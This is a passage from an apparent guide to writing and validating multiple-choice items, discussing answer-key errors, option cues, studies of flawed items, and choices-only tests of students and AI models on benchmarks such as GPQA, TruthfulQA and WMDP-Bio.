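GPQA's strictest subset, Diamond, follows a rule of this type. It contains 198 questions that both validators answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. A validator who admits a mistake has already seen the writer's answer, though, and may be giving in to it. When Recchia and colleagues had new experts go through the Diamond questions, the experts disagreed with the answer key on seven, and an original validator had already expressed doubt about several of those. The new experts may have missed other errors because they were reviewing worked solutions that led to the keyed answer.

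GPQA also shows why a changed item needs another review. One physics question refers to the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, but Kraus operators describe processes that act on states. The first validator liked the question and didn't mention the error. The second pointed it out, but the procedure allowed only one revision, after the first validator's review, so the error stayed in.

### What these checks can't do

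Experts may agree because they share a mistake. GPQA's creator accepts that two validators may choose the key for the wrong reason and guesses that this is rare, but has not measured it. Shared mistakes are more likely when the experts learned the subject from the same teachers or textbooks. More than half of the graduate students who answered the item about bass in a lake chose the same misconception, and a validator from that group could easily have approved it as the key.

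Automatic screening doesn't solve this yet. Song and Park checked their city-name method against the MMLU-Redux annotations. Experts had marked nine of the 373 questions as flawed, and the method flagged two of those nine and no others. Adding a language model that looked for unclear wording raised the number found to four, but also produced seven false alarms. The three models behind the city-name method were small, and stronger ones might do better. But even a stronger model wouldn't find a second correct answer among the distractors, because the method replaces them.

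In some subjects, competent people disagree about the right answer. Recchia and colleagues tested grammar questions in Lojban, an invented language with formal rules, and one of their two reviewers argued that 18 of the 48 questions had no grammatical option. The other reviewer explained that Lojban speakers dispute whether breaking the relevant rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither doctor chose the key. Recchia and colleagues had picked questions on which an AI model disagreed with the key, so the set probably contains more bad keys than usual. But the exam was American and most of the doctors were trained in British practice, so some answers may have been right in only one of the two countries.

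A national exam can have the same problem. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam* (2024) examines six questions on which the model's answers repeatedly differed from the official key. A panel of three experts upheld the key on three and could not agree on an answer to the other three. The exam authority had already excluded two of the three disputed questions from the final score because they distinguished poorly between strong and weak students.

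A writer who finds such a dispute can sometimes put the authority in the stem, for example by asking what a named guideline recommends. The item then has one correct answer, but it tests whether students know the guideline. If the test isn't meant to measure that, the writer should drop the item or ask for a written answer in which students can argue their case.

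## Wording the options so that they do not point to the answer

Writers who have defended an item against other experts usually have a carefully worded key. They take less care with the distractors, which only have to be false. The key may then be long and precise while the three distractors are short and blunt, so a test-taker who knows nothing about the subject can get the mark by picking the longest option. Testing specialists call this kind of giveaway a cue, and they call skill at exploiting cues test-wiseness.

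### Where the rules come from

Textbooks on testing gave advice about cues long before anyone collected it. In *A Quantitative Review of Research on Multiple-Choice Item Writing* (1985), Haladyna and Downing reviewed the research on 45 rules from the textbooks. In 1989, they published a list of 43 rules drawn from 46 textbooks and other sources, and gave each rule a "validity by consensus", meaning that its authority came from agreement among the textbook authors. Haladyna conceded in *Advances in Item Design* (1990) that there was "little scientific basis" for item writing and that most writers relied on personal experience or a mentor's advice.

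Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, reduced the 1989 list to 31 rules and checked them against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews published since 1990. The 1989 list advised against humour in the options, but the 2002 list allows it if it suits the teacher and the class. ADEA's *Item-Writing Guidelines/Rules/Suggestions/Advice as Derived from 46 Authoritative Textbooks* (2006) reprints the 1989 list for dental educators and adds a note that research had come to favour stems phrased as questions over incomplete sentences.

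The advice on wording options has hardly changed. Haladyna restated it in 2022 with examples of bad items, and *The Art and Science of Item Writing* (Schmauder, Daugherty and colleagues, 2025) did so for university teachers with examples of corrected items.

### The cues, rule by rule

| Rule for the options | What a test-taker can exploit if the writer breaks it |
|---|---|
| Similar length and detail | The key is the longest option, because the writer has qualified it |
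| Same grammar, fitting the stem | Options that don't complete the stem's sentence drop out |
| Same category | Options that are the wrong kind of thing drop out |
| No word from the stem in the key alone | The matching word points to the key |
| No "always" or "never" | Sweeping claims are usually false, so they drop out |
| No single pair of opposites containing the key | One of the two is probably right, so the other options drop out |
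| No overlap between options | An option that implies another can't be the only correct answer |
| No parts that recur mainly in the key | The key is the option that shares most with the others |
| No absurd options | They drop out |
| Key in varied positions | A guesser can favour the writer's usual position |

Balepur and colleagues collected examples of such mistakes from AI benchmarks. One stem asks "Who has blood and parents?" and the options are a person, a blood bank, a vein, capillaries and a hospital. Only a person can be a "who". Another stem ends "an object that orbits the", and one option is "mars", which doesn't fit after "the". When options overlap, logic can rule one out. If "a bird" and "a parrot" are both options, "a parrot" can't be the key, because "a bird" would then be right too.

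Haladyna's list of words to avoid includes "always", "never", "completely" and "perfect", because writers tend to use them in distractors. Deleting the word can turn the distractor into a second correct answer, though. "Aspirin always relieves headaches" is false, but "Aspirin relieves headaches" is a fair statement of what the drug does. If "always" is the only thing that makes a distractor wrong, the writer needs a different distractor. Hedges can also hint at the answer. If the key contains "usually" and the distractors are flat assertions, the key sounds more carefully checked.

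Haladyna writes that a word shared by the stem and one option suggests that the option is correct, and that if it isn't, the item is a trick. Calling it a trick goes too far, because a shared word in a distractor misleads only people who were matching words instead of answering the question.

Parts that recur across options are harder to notice. In an example from Haladyna, students choose which condiments are best on kebabs from "salt and pepper", "sugar and spice", "salt and spice", and "spice and pepper". Spice appears three times, salt and pepper twice each, and sugar once. A student who counts will reject "sugar and spice", but "salt and spice" ties with "spice and pepper", so the cue only narrows the choice. The cue is stronger when a writer makes each distractor by changing one part of the key, because the key then shares something with every other option.

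Two rules on the 2002 list, to put numbers in order and to vary the position of the key, can conflict. In the earlier example, 43 − 27, the three most common errors give 24, 26 and 70, all larger than the correct answer, 16. The same errors give answers that are too large in every two-digit subtraction that needs borrowing, so with the options in ascending order, the key would always be A. Shuffling the options wouldn't help much, because the key would still be the smallest number. The writer needs some distractors below the key, such as 15, even though students would reach it only by a slip.

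One item can also give away the answer to another. A stem that begins "When Chamberlain declared war in September 1939" gives the answer to an item asking who was prime minister at the time, even if the two items are ten pages apart.

### Repairing an item with five cues

Most people outside farming and botany have never met the word "vernalisation", so it makes a good test of what cues can do. This item breaks five of the rules:

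Vernalisation of winter wheat is an

A. treatment that always kills mildew  
B. method of drying the harvested grain  
C. exposure to warmth  
D. exposure of the young plants to several weeks of winter cold, after which they can flower

The word "an" rules out A and B, and "always" is another reason to distrust A. C and D are opposites, so one of them is probably right. D, which is the key, repeats "winter" from the stem and is by far the longest option. In the guessing formula, the number of live options *m* falls from 4 to 2 at the word "an" and to 1 by the end, so a student who knows nothing about wheat gets the mark every time.

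The writer can remove the cues one at a time:

1. **Grammar.** Turn the unfinished sentence into a question, "What is the vernalisation of winter wheat?", and give each option its own article.
2. **"Always".** Change A to "A treatment that protects the plants from mildew". This is still wrong, because vernalisation has nothing to do with mildew.
3. **Length.** Cut the key to "An exposure to winter cold that enables the plants to flower" and extend C to match. The rest of the detail protected the key against objections that nobody is likely to raise.
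4. **Echo.** Take "winter" out of the key. That isn't enough, because a test-taker can still connect winter wheat with cold, so take it out of the stem as well.
5. **Opposites.** Keep warmth, which is the best distractor in the item. "Vernal" means "of the spring", and a student who knows that may think of warmer weather. Add a second contrast, between flowering and sprouting, and use it to replace the options about mildew and drying.

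The repaired item reads:

What is the vernalisation of wheat?

A. An exposure to cold that enables the plants to flower  
B. An exposure to cold that enables the seeds to sprout  
C. An exposure to warmth that enables the plants to flower  
D. An exposure to warmth that enables the seeds to sprout

Cold, warmth, flowering and sprouting now appear twice each, so students can't find the answer by counting them. The distractors follow Guttman and Schlesinger's method of getting one or more features of the answer wrong. Few students may make both mistakes and choose D, but without it cold and flowering would appear twice and warmth and sprouting once, which would lead a student who counted to A. B is wrong because it describes cold stratification, a treatment for seeds that won't sprout without a cold spell. Students now have to know what the cold is for, which the original item didn't test.

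Tidying the form of the options can leave a cue in their meaning. One of the repaired items by Schmauder and colleagues asks how the system of alliances contributed to the outbreak of the First World War. The options match in tone and grammar and are in alphabetical order. But three of them have the alliances preventing conflict, discouraging mobilisation or delaying war, and only one has them escalating regional tensions into a global conflict. Something that contributed to a war is unlikely to have prevented it, so a student can find the key from the stem alone. Better distractors would describe false ways in which alliances led to war, for example that they obliged Italy to join Germany's attack in 1914. (Italy stayed neutral.)

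Their repaired biology item has a similar problem. A researcher applies a herbicide that disrupts chloroplasts, and the student must choose the likely effect. The key begins with "Decreased", while one distractor begins with "Enhanced" and the other two with "Increased". Both items would pass a checklist on form, so it is worth trying the options on someone who hasn't seen the stem.

### What the rules rest on

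In *Item-writing Rules*, Frey, Petersen and colleagues (2005) identified 40 rules that appeared in at least two of the 20 textbooks they reviewed. Ten of the rules are meant to control test-wiseness. Frey and colleagues also reviewed the research behind the 2002 list and found only four specific rules with support that no other study contradicted. For two of those, the support was a single study.

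The experiments are mostly about question formats, and Downing (2005) summarises them in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*. Options that combine other options, such as "A and C", generally make a test worse, as do stems that don't ask a clear question. The results on negative stems, "all of the above" and "none of the above" are mixed. The rules on length, grammar, echoed words and absolute terms rest mainly on textbooks, which are weaker support than their number suggests because textbook authors read one another.

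There is still a good argument for these rules, since anyone can see how "an" eliminates "treatment", but it doesn't establish how many marks a cue is worth. A cue helps test-takers only if it points to the key more often than chance. If the longest option is the key in a quarter of a test's four-option items, choosing the longest is no better than guessing. One long key therefore does little harm, but if a writer's keys are usually the longest options, test-takers can gain marks without knowing the answers.

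### What flawed items do to pass rates

Downing's own study is the best-known evidence that breaking the rules matters. He took four exams that first- and second-year medical students had sat in basic science courses. Three raters, who had not seen the results, checked each item against the 31 rules and classed 100 of the 219 items as flawed. The flawed items were harder than the sound ones by 4, 7 and 15 percentage points on three of the exams and no harder on the fourth. Each item already had its own pass mark, so Downing could work out who would have passed on the sound items alone and who on the flawed items alone:

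| Exam | Students | Flawed items | Passed the real exam | Passed on sound items alone | Passed on flawed items alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 199 | 27 of 72 | 191 | 187 | 178 |
| B | 179 | 26 of 40 | 171 | 169 | 165 |
| C | 177 | 28 of 54 | 133 | 151 | 89 |
| D | 194 | 19 of 53 | 142 | 139 | 142 |
| All | 749 | 100 of 219 | 637 | 646 | 574 |

In 102 cases a student passed on the sound items and failed on the flawed ones, and in 30 cases the reverse happened. Downing concluded that perhaps 10–15% of students had failed when they should have passed, "due solely to flawed item formats and the ineptitude of test item writers".

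His figures don't support a number that large. No student sat an exam made only of flawed items. The real exams mixed both kinds, and 637 students passed, only nine fewer than would have passed on the sound items alone. Exam C accounts for 62 of the 72 passes that separate the last two columns. The flawed and sound items also asked about different things, so the flawed items in exam C may have covered harder material.

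The study also has little to do with cues. The raters recorded unfocused stems, negative stems, "all of the above" and similar format problems. Eight of the 100 flawed items mixed categories in their options, for example two diagnoses with three laboratory findings. No item was recorded as having a long key, an echoed word or an absolute term. A follow-up by the testing firm Measurement Research Associates, which used data from a real exam and an arbitrary pass mark of 65%, also has little to do with cues. In it, 37% of candidates passed on the flawed items, 71% on the sound ones and 52% on all of them, but the flaws were negative stems and true/false questions in multiple-choice form.

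Tarrant and Ware (2008), in *The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement*, seem to have found the opposite. They examined ten test papers from a nursing programme in Hong Kong and judged 47.3% of the items flawed. Leaving out the flawed items lowered the pass rate from 94.3% to 90.6% but raised the share of students scoring 80% or more from 14.5% to 20.9%. They concluded that flawed items penalised strong students but did not hurt borderline ones.

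The results of the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Tarrant and Ware compared the whole test with its sound items alone, whereas Downing compared sound items with flawed ones. Tarrant and Ware's comparison gives a difference in the same direction as theirs for three of Downing's four exams, since more students passed exams A, B and D as given than would have passed on the sound items alone.

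Test length may explain much of this. Dropping 47% of the items increases the effect of luck on a student's percentage score by about a third. If most students are comfortably above the pass mark, the extra variation pushes some below it and others above 80%, even if the dropped items were as good as the rest. A fair study would also drop the same number of items at random and compare the results.

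### Why the studies conflict

A key that stands out should make an item easier, while a confusing stem should make it harder, so a study that counts both simply as flaws may find no effect because the two cancel out. Moore (2026) tested this idea in *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* by sorting 19 flaws into those that give cues, those that confuse and those that change the structure of the task. He used software to look for them in 1,230 items from medical licensing exams, primary-school mathematics and a university database course.

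Confusing flaws slowed test-takers down by 14% to 29%. Items with cues took slightly longer to answer, if anything, although they should have been quicker. Overall, neither type of flaw significantly affected how many people got the medical and mathematics items wrong. Moore's explanation for the conflicting studies is plausible, but his data confirm only the part about confusion.

Moore suggests that cues may raise scores without saving time. Or the software may flag patterns that no test-taker could use. It found cues in 30% of the medical licensing items, most often a word shared by the stem and the key. In a long description of a patient, some overlap is almost unavoidable and may not help the candidate.

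Sajjad, Iltaf and Khan (2020), in *Nonfunctional distractor analysis*, studied a medical school exam of 181 items, 112 of which had at least one distractor that fewer than 5% of students chose. Among those 112, reviewers found 14 items with logical cues, 11 with linguistic cues and only three with options of uneven length. They found nothing wrong with 23. Many more items, 45, tested simple recall, where students may know the answer and ignore the distractors however well they are worded. Sajjad and colleagues didn't look for flaws in the 69 items whose distractors all worked, so the study can't show that cues caused students to ignore distractors in the other 112.

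### An audit of AI benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues applied a 19-rule list from nursing education to 12 AI benchmarks, using language models as judges. The rules cover most of the cues in the table above, as well as unclear stems, negative wording and "all of the above". The audit sampled up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. By the standard of the nursing researchers who drew up the list, an item that breaks two or more rules is unacceptable. These are the results for seven of the benchmarks, with the average accuracy of ten language models on the two groups of items:

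| Benchmark | Where the items came from | Items breaking two or more rules | Accuracy on those items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science exams | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| AQuA | Mathematics exams | 44% | 68% | 81% |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 64% | 77% | 83% |
| OpenBookQA | Crowdworkers | 90% | 86% | 92% |
| PIQA | Crowdworkers | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| CommonsenseQA | Crowdworkers | 96% | 77% | 89% |
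| HellaSwag | Generated by a model | 100% | 78% | no such items |

Items from educators' exams broke fewer rules than items from crowdworkers or automatic methods. Among the benchmarks that didn't come from exams, SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with the help of language models, had the fewest violations. HellaSwag did poorly partly because of its format. It asks for the best ending to a passage, so its stems are incomplete by design, which the rules forbid.

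Averaged over all the benchmarks, the models scored 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 84% on the others. If cues were the main problem, the flawed items should have been easier. The types of violation help explain why they weren't. Of the five most common, three make an item confusing (unclear stems, unclear language and stems that don't state the question directly) and two should make it easier (grammatical mismatches and implausible distractors). As in the studies of students, nobody rewrote the flawed items and retested them, so some of the gap may come from harder subject matter.

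The violations also affected how the models ranked. When Balepur and colleagues dropped every item that broke two or more rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The ranking changed less when they removed the same number of items at random, a control that Tarrant and Ware's study lacks. The differences at the top are small, however, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 96.1% and GPT-5 at 95.8%.

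### How far to trust the judges

The audit is only as good as its judges. Balepur and colleagues compared them with human labels, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most checks find no violation. On the benchmark items, a judge that never reported a violation would agree with the human labels 74% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

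Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge of the 23 models tested, agreed with the human labels on 82% of the benchmark checks (kappa 0.53). On student exam items that other researchers had labelled earlier, it agreed on 86% (kappa 0.33), but a judge that never reported a violation would have agreed on 93%. The human labels are not perfect either. The benchmark annotators were computer science graduate students, although two of them agreed on at least 85% of the checks for every rule.

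The published figures allow a rough estimate of the best judge's errors. On benchmark items, about a third of the violations it reported were false alarms, and it missed about a third of the real ones. On the student exams, about seven in ten reports were false alarms, which is about two false alarms for every item checked against 19 rules. That is enough to make many sound items look unacceptable. The audit reported a similar number of broken rules in MMLU, which also comes from exams, with an average of just over two per item.

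The real count for MMLU may therefore be much lower. The audit should be somewhat more accurate than this estimate implies, because it used whichever model agreed best with humans on each rule, and the judges may have caught some flaws that the human raters missed. The gap between exam items and crowdsourced ones is more reliable, since false alarms would have to be far more common on crowdsourced items to produce it.

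### Repairs that cause new flaws

Like each change to the vernalisation item, larger repairs need a second look. In GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, the judges found unequal option lengths in 43% of items, down from 52%, but grammatical mismatches in 79%, up from 68%.

Balepur and colleagues also asked three language models to correct items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, using a list of each item's flaws. The share of items breaking two or more rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%. However, between 56% and 68% of the rewritten items, depending on the model, had a flaw that the original did not. The judges' own errors inflate these figures, but a writer who repairs one cue should still check the item against all the rules again.

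## Testing whether the options can be answered without the question

A checklist catches only the cues listed on it. To find others, a writer can run a choices-only test, which hides the question and checks whether people or AI models still pick the correct answer. If they do well, they can earn marks without reading the questions.

The checklist is still needed, because a choices-only test would miss cues that depend on the stem, such as the "an" and the repeated "winter" in the first version of the vernalisation item. The test could catch that item's long key and pair of opposites.

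### The procedure

1. Remove the stems and shuffle the options within each item.
2. Ask a test-taker to pick the key of every item, guessing where necessary.
3. Compare the share of correct picks with chance.
4. Ask how the test-taker chose, then repair or drop the items that gave themselves away.

Blind guessers score, on average, one divided by the number of options. Luck makes their scores vary around this chance level, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the chance score and *n* is the number of items. With 200 four-option items, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or about 3 percentage points. Blind guessers score above 31% only two or three times in a hundred, so a higher score is evidence that the options give away answers. On a class test of 40 such items, the standard error is nearly 7 points, and a score would have to reach about 39% to be similarly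 strong evidence, so a small effect will usually go unnoticed.

Shuffling the options matters because some test-takers favour a position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran the test on a bank of 11,990 four-option items that Ukraine publishes for candidates for appeal-court judgeships. The small model Llama 3.1 8B picked option A on 92% of items and scored 29.2% without the questions. On nearly 8,000 items, that is more than eight standard errors above chance, but only because the key is often at A. Putting the key in each of the four positions in turn and averaging the results removes this effect. A model that picks A regardless of content then gets almost everything right in one round and almost nothing in the other three, and averages 25%.

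An overall score doesn't show which items give away their answers, since a guesser gets a quarter of all items right anyway. Ovcharov therefore showed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, only the options of each item, in eight random orders. A blind guesser would pick the correct answer all eight times on about one item in 65,000. Haiku did so on 1,419 items, or 11.8% of the bank, and never picked the correct answer on another 29.3%. The leak was concentrated in a minority of items, which the average score of 38.3% doesn't show.

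A researcher can also train a classifier, a program that learns to tell keys from distractors, on the options of some items and then test it on the rest. This is more thorough than prompting a model with the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) reports results for both methods, using the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on the ten-option benchmark MMLU-Pro. Given only the options, the model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training. A prompted model can use only general patterns, whereas a trained one can also learn patterns specific to these items, such as a tendency for keys to be hedged. Students can't train on the exam they are sitting, but they can learn such patterns from the same teacher's old papers. Training needs many items, so the writer of a 200-item test will probably have to rely on prompting.

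### Students without the passage

In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students SAT reading questions without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and the questions that are hard with the passage were also hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the task substantially measures something other than reading comprehension.

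This test is milder than the choices-only test because the students could still read the stems. Several stems about one passage also reveal some of its content, and people guess better when they see more stems.

The College Board later introduced a new version of the SAT, and Education Week (1994) reported a study that compared students who answered its reading questions without the passages with 10,000 who had taken the new test in trials. The students without passages again beat chance but did worse than the others, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. Half of them said that skipping the passages might help if time was short, though most recommended reading them. Researchers at ETS, which develops the SAT, accept that test-takers can answer some reading questions without the passages even on carefully constructed tests (Powers and Wilson, 1993, *Passage Dependence of the New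 SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*). A 1999 study of the new test, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, classed more than 60% of the items as flawed.

Researchers disagreed about what the scores meant. Freedle and Kostin defended the test in 1994. Katz's group replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, stressing the high correlation between students' scores with and without the passages. They reasoned that the two scores wouldn't be so closely related if the passage made the difference. But people who read well have usually read a lot, so they know more and are better at working out what a missing text probably said. The correlation would appear whether students were using tricks or the skills the test is supposed to measure. The same argument has come up again with AI models.

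Options can contain cues that people cannot use. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured how much of Wikipedia is about each option and found that the key tends to be the one with the most coverage. Always picking that option, without the stem, scored 34.0% on a set of school science items where chance is 25%. On an immunopharmacology exam it scored only 27.4%, which is within two standard errors of chance for 489 items. Zotos and colleagues then showed people sets of options and asked which term most others would recognise. They did not generally choose the key, and in some sets they thought the terms that Wikipedia covers more were less familiar. The key's share of Wikipedia also did not help predict which exam items students found easy. A language model trained on large amounts of text may have an advantage over students here.

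### Models without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran the choices-only test on four language models and three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer position. Llama 2 had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones.

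They also tested whether the models had memorised the benchmarks. They kept each question but made its four options identical, blanked them out or removed them, so that only a model that had seen the item before could name the right letter. The models almost never beat the baseline. Judging each option separately didn't fully explain the scores either, which suggests that the models were comparing the options.

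These models are long outdated, and stronger ones do better. In a later choices-only test, GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A trained classifier does better still. The table gives results from Chandak and colleagues. Its last column gives *k*, the share of answers known, found by solving the guessing formula in the first section: *k* = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

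| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy of the trained classifier | Items answered beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |

Chandak and colleagues treat their accuracies as a lower bound on the share of items that a model can solve without the question. This overstates the problem, because the accuracies include lucky guesses. The last column is a fairer estimate. There, TruthfulQA v2 is 17 points below HellaSwag instead of 4, and MMLU-Pro looks much easier to answer without the question than MMLU, although their raw accuracies are nearly the same.

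In an earlier check without the questions, prompted models had done worse on GoldenSwag, the cleaned-up HellaSwag, than on the original, but the trained classifier did better. A repair can therefore remove the cues that a model notices without training but leave, or even concentrate, others that a model can learn.

### How the true answers in TruthfulQA stood out

TruthfulQA was originally a free-answer test, and its makers collected many paraphrases of each wrong answer to help with marking. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that when these became options, several distractors could say the same thing. Only one option in an item can be right, so a test-taker can rule out options that share a meaning and pick the odd one out. TurnTrout's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) showed that a simple decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no checks, could score 79.6% with the question hidden.

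The makers responded with version 2, which pairs the key with a single distractor, so no option can be the odd one out. The classifier's 83% comes from this version. The way true answers begin may explain part of that score. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from the University of Utah, reports that 25% of true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation such as "No", against 6% of false ones. Suppose a test-taker picks the option that opens with a negation when only one does, and otherwise guesses. If the openings of the two options are independent, only the true answer opens with a negation in 0.25 × 0.94, or 23.5%, of items, and only the false one does in 4.5%. The test-taker gets the 23.5% right plus half of the remaining 72%, for a score of 59.5%. That is nearly ten points above chance from one feature, and the audit lists six such features.

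### A benchmark of hazardous knowledge

WMDP-Bio is a four-option benchmark of biology knowledge, used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Researchers use it to check whether a safeguard has kept such knowledge out of a model, so a safe model that guesses well could look dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) gave three models the options without the questions, and they scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. Always picking the longest option scored 46%. All three models chose the correct answer on 405 of the 1,273 items (31.8%), compared with about 20 if they had guessed independently at random.

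Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, at least for the best of the three. The developer of Llama 3.3 reports that the model's training data end in December 2023, before the benchmark came out in March 2024.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 items and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. The name is a little too strong. If Llama 3.3 got 54.7% of all the items right, it must have picked the key on about 291 of the remaining 868, or 33.5%, which is more than five standard errors above chance. The filter removed only the items that all three models got right, so it kept those that only one or two could answer.

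### Separable options or a guessed question

Chandak and colleagues see high choices-only scores as a defect of the multiple-choice format, because a test-taker only has to tell one option from the others and doesn't have to produce an answer. If a classifier can do this without seeing the question, a high score on the benchmark may not reflect the ability to answer.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, disagree that it is always a defect when options can be answered without the question. They gave 12 models only the options of 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks and had them write out their reasoning. One of the researchers then sorted 180 of these texts, all on ARC, by strategy. Some models used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, eliminated false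 options, noticed what options had in common (three were non-renewable resources, for example), or guessed the missing question and answered it. When a model guessed at the question and picked the key, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a distractor.

The following year, Balepur and colleagues built this distinction into BenchMarker, the toolkit behind the audit of writing flaws. Three models answer each item from the options alone and then guess what the question was. One of them, GPT-5, also judges whether the guesses match the real question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models pick the key but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, models answered correctly from the options 83% of the time, but only 6% of items counted as having a shortcut. (The 83% matches the trained classifier's score on version 2 only by coincidence.)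 The measure flagged 31% of items on HellaSwag and 12% on MMLU.

One example item has four options: a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A test-taker could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which takes no relevant knowledge. Another could guess that the question is about recycling and use the knowledge it is meant to test, picking the soda can because the rest don't belong in the recycling bin.

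The fall from 83% to 6% is too steep to take at face value. The models guess the question after choosing an option, so a correct guess doesn't prove that it led to the answer. In TruthfulQA, the options often contain most of the question. Given options such as "Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis" and "No, cracking your knuckles is harmless", anyone can reconstruct the question, including somebody who picked the second option only because it starts with "No". BenchMarker would class that choice as benign. The decision tree can't guess questions, yet it does nearly as well as the reasoning models. The true rate of shortcuts in TruthfulQA must lie between 6% and 83%.

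The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 82% of items in a validation set, compared with 64% for a baseline that labels every item free of shortcuts.

There is also evidence against the view that separable options mean superficial cues. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to hazardous biology. If the 405 items that all three models could answer without the question had depended only on features like length, removing biology from the training data should hardly have affected scores on them. It affected them a lot:

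| Training data | Accuracy on the 405 leaking items | Accuracy on the other 868 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Hazardous biology removed (strict filter) | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The strict filter halved the score on the leaking items, from 48 points above the 25% expected from guessing to 24. The score on the other items fell by almost the same proportion, from 18 points above chance to just under 10. O'Brien and colleagues take the gap between the scores before filtering, 73.3% and 43.2%, as confirmation that the leaking items contain exploitable patterns. Some surely do, but much of the advantage disappears when the biology is filtered out, so a model seems to need some knowledge of the subject to exploit the patterns. The leaking items may also be easier, since a model that can spot a true statement without the question will probably find it easier with the question too.

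The Ukrainian exam gave a similar result. Its options are complete legal statements, and Ovcharov tried several ways of picking the key without understanding them. Choosing the longest option scored 27.8%, and choosing the one with the most words scored 30.1%. Searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the exact words of each option scored 12.8%, worse than guessing. Haiku's 38.3% therefore came from something else, which Ovcharov calls plausibility. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first is language from the civil code, so test-takers can pick it without the question, but probably only if they know the code.

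How much it matters that an item can be answered from its options alone depends on what the item is meant to test. If it tests whether candidates know the law, recognising a correct statement of the law is at least part of the skill, although a candidate who recognises the statement may not be able to say when it applies. If it tests whether someone has understood a passage or can work through a problem, a test-taker who skips the passage or problem hasn't shown that ability, however clever the reasoning. Chandak and colleagues are mainly interested in whether models can produce answers, so they count any success without the question against the item. In a test of factual knowledge, the easiest items to object to are those whose key can be spotted by someone who doesn't know the subject, and the written reasoning in step 4 of the procedure is the best available way to find them.

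### When the model can read the question

A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it is there. To check for this, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, looked for pairs of items that could share the same two options but have different keys. For example, both questions might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct for one and the rain for the other. A model that ignores the questions and picks the option it prefers gets one right and one wrong, so it can't score above 50%. They collected 820 such questions, without writing any, by searching six commonsense benchmarks for items whose keys appeared among each other's distractors.

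They then ranked 12 models on the original items and on the paired ones. A model that owed its position to shortcuts should have dropped in the second ranking, but none dropped markedly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 with one prompt and 0.91 with another. Those values mean that 62 or 63 of the 66 possible pairs of models kept their order.

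This is good evidence about rankings but weak evidence about scores. If every model gained ten points from shortcuts, the order would stay the same and all the scores would be too high. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, and most did poorly on the choices-only test by today's standards. A shortcut that only the strongest models can use could change rankings now, though it couldn't then.

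In BenchMarker, a more recent check, ten models averaged 73% on items with shortcuts and 77% on the rest across the 12 benchmarks. Removing the items with shortcuts didn't change the models' ranking. If the models had relied on shortcuts, those items should have been easier. But an item gets this label only if the models misread what it was about, so the label may pick out unusual questions, which tend to be hard. Nobody has yet removed the shortcuts from a large set of items and measured how far scores fall when models can see the questions.

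### Repairing the exothermic-reaction item

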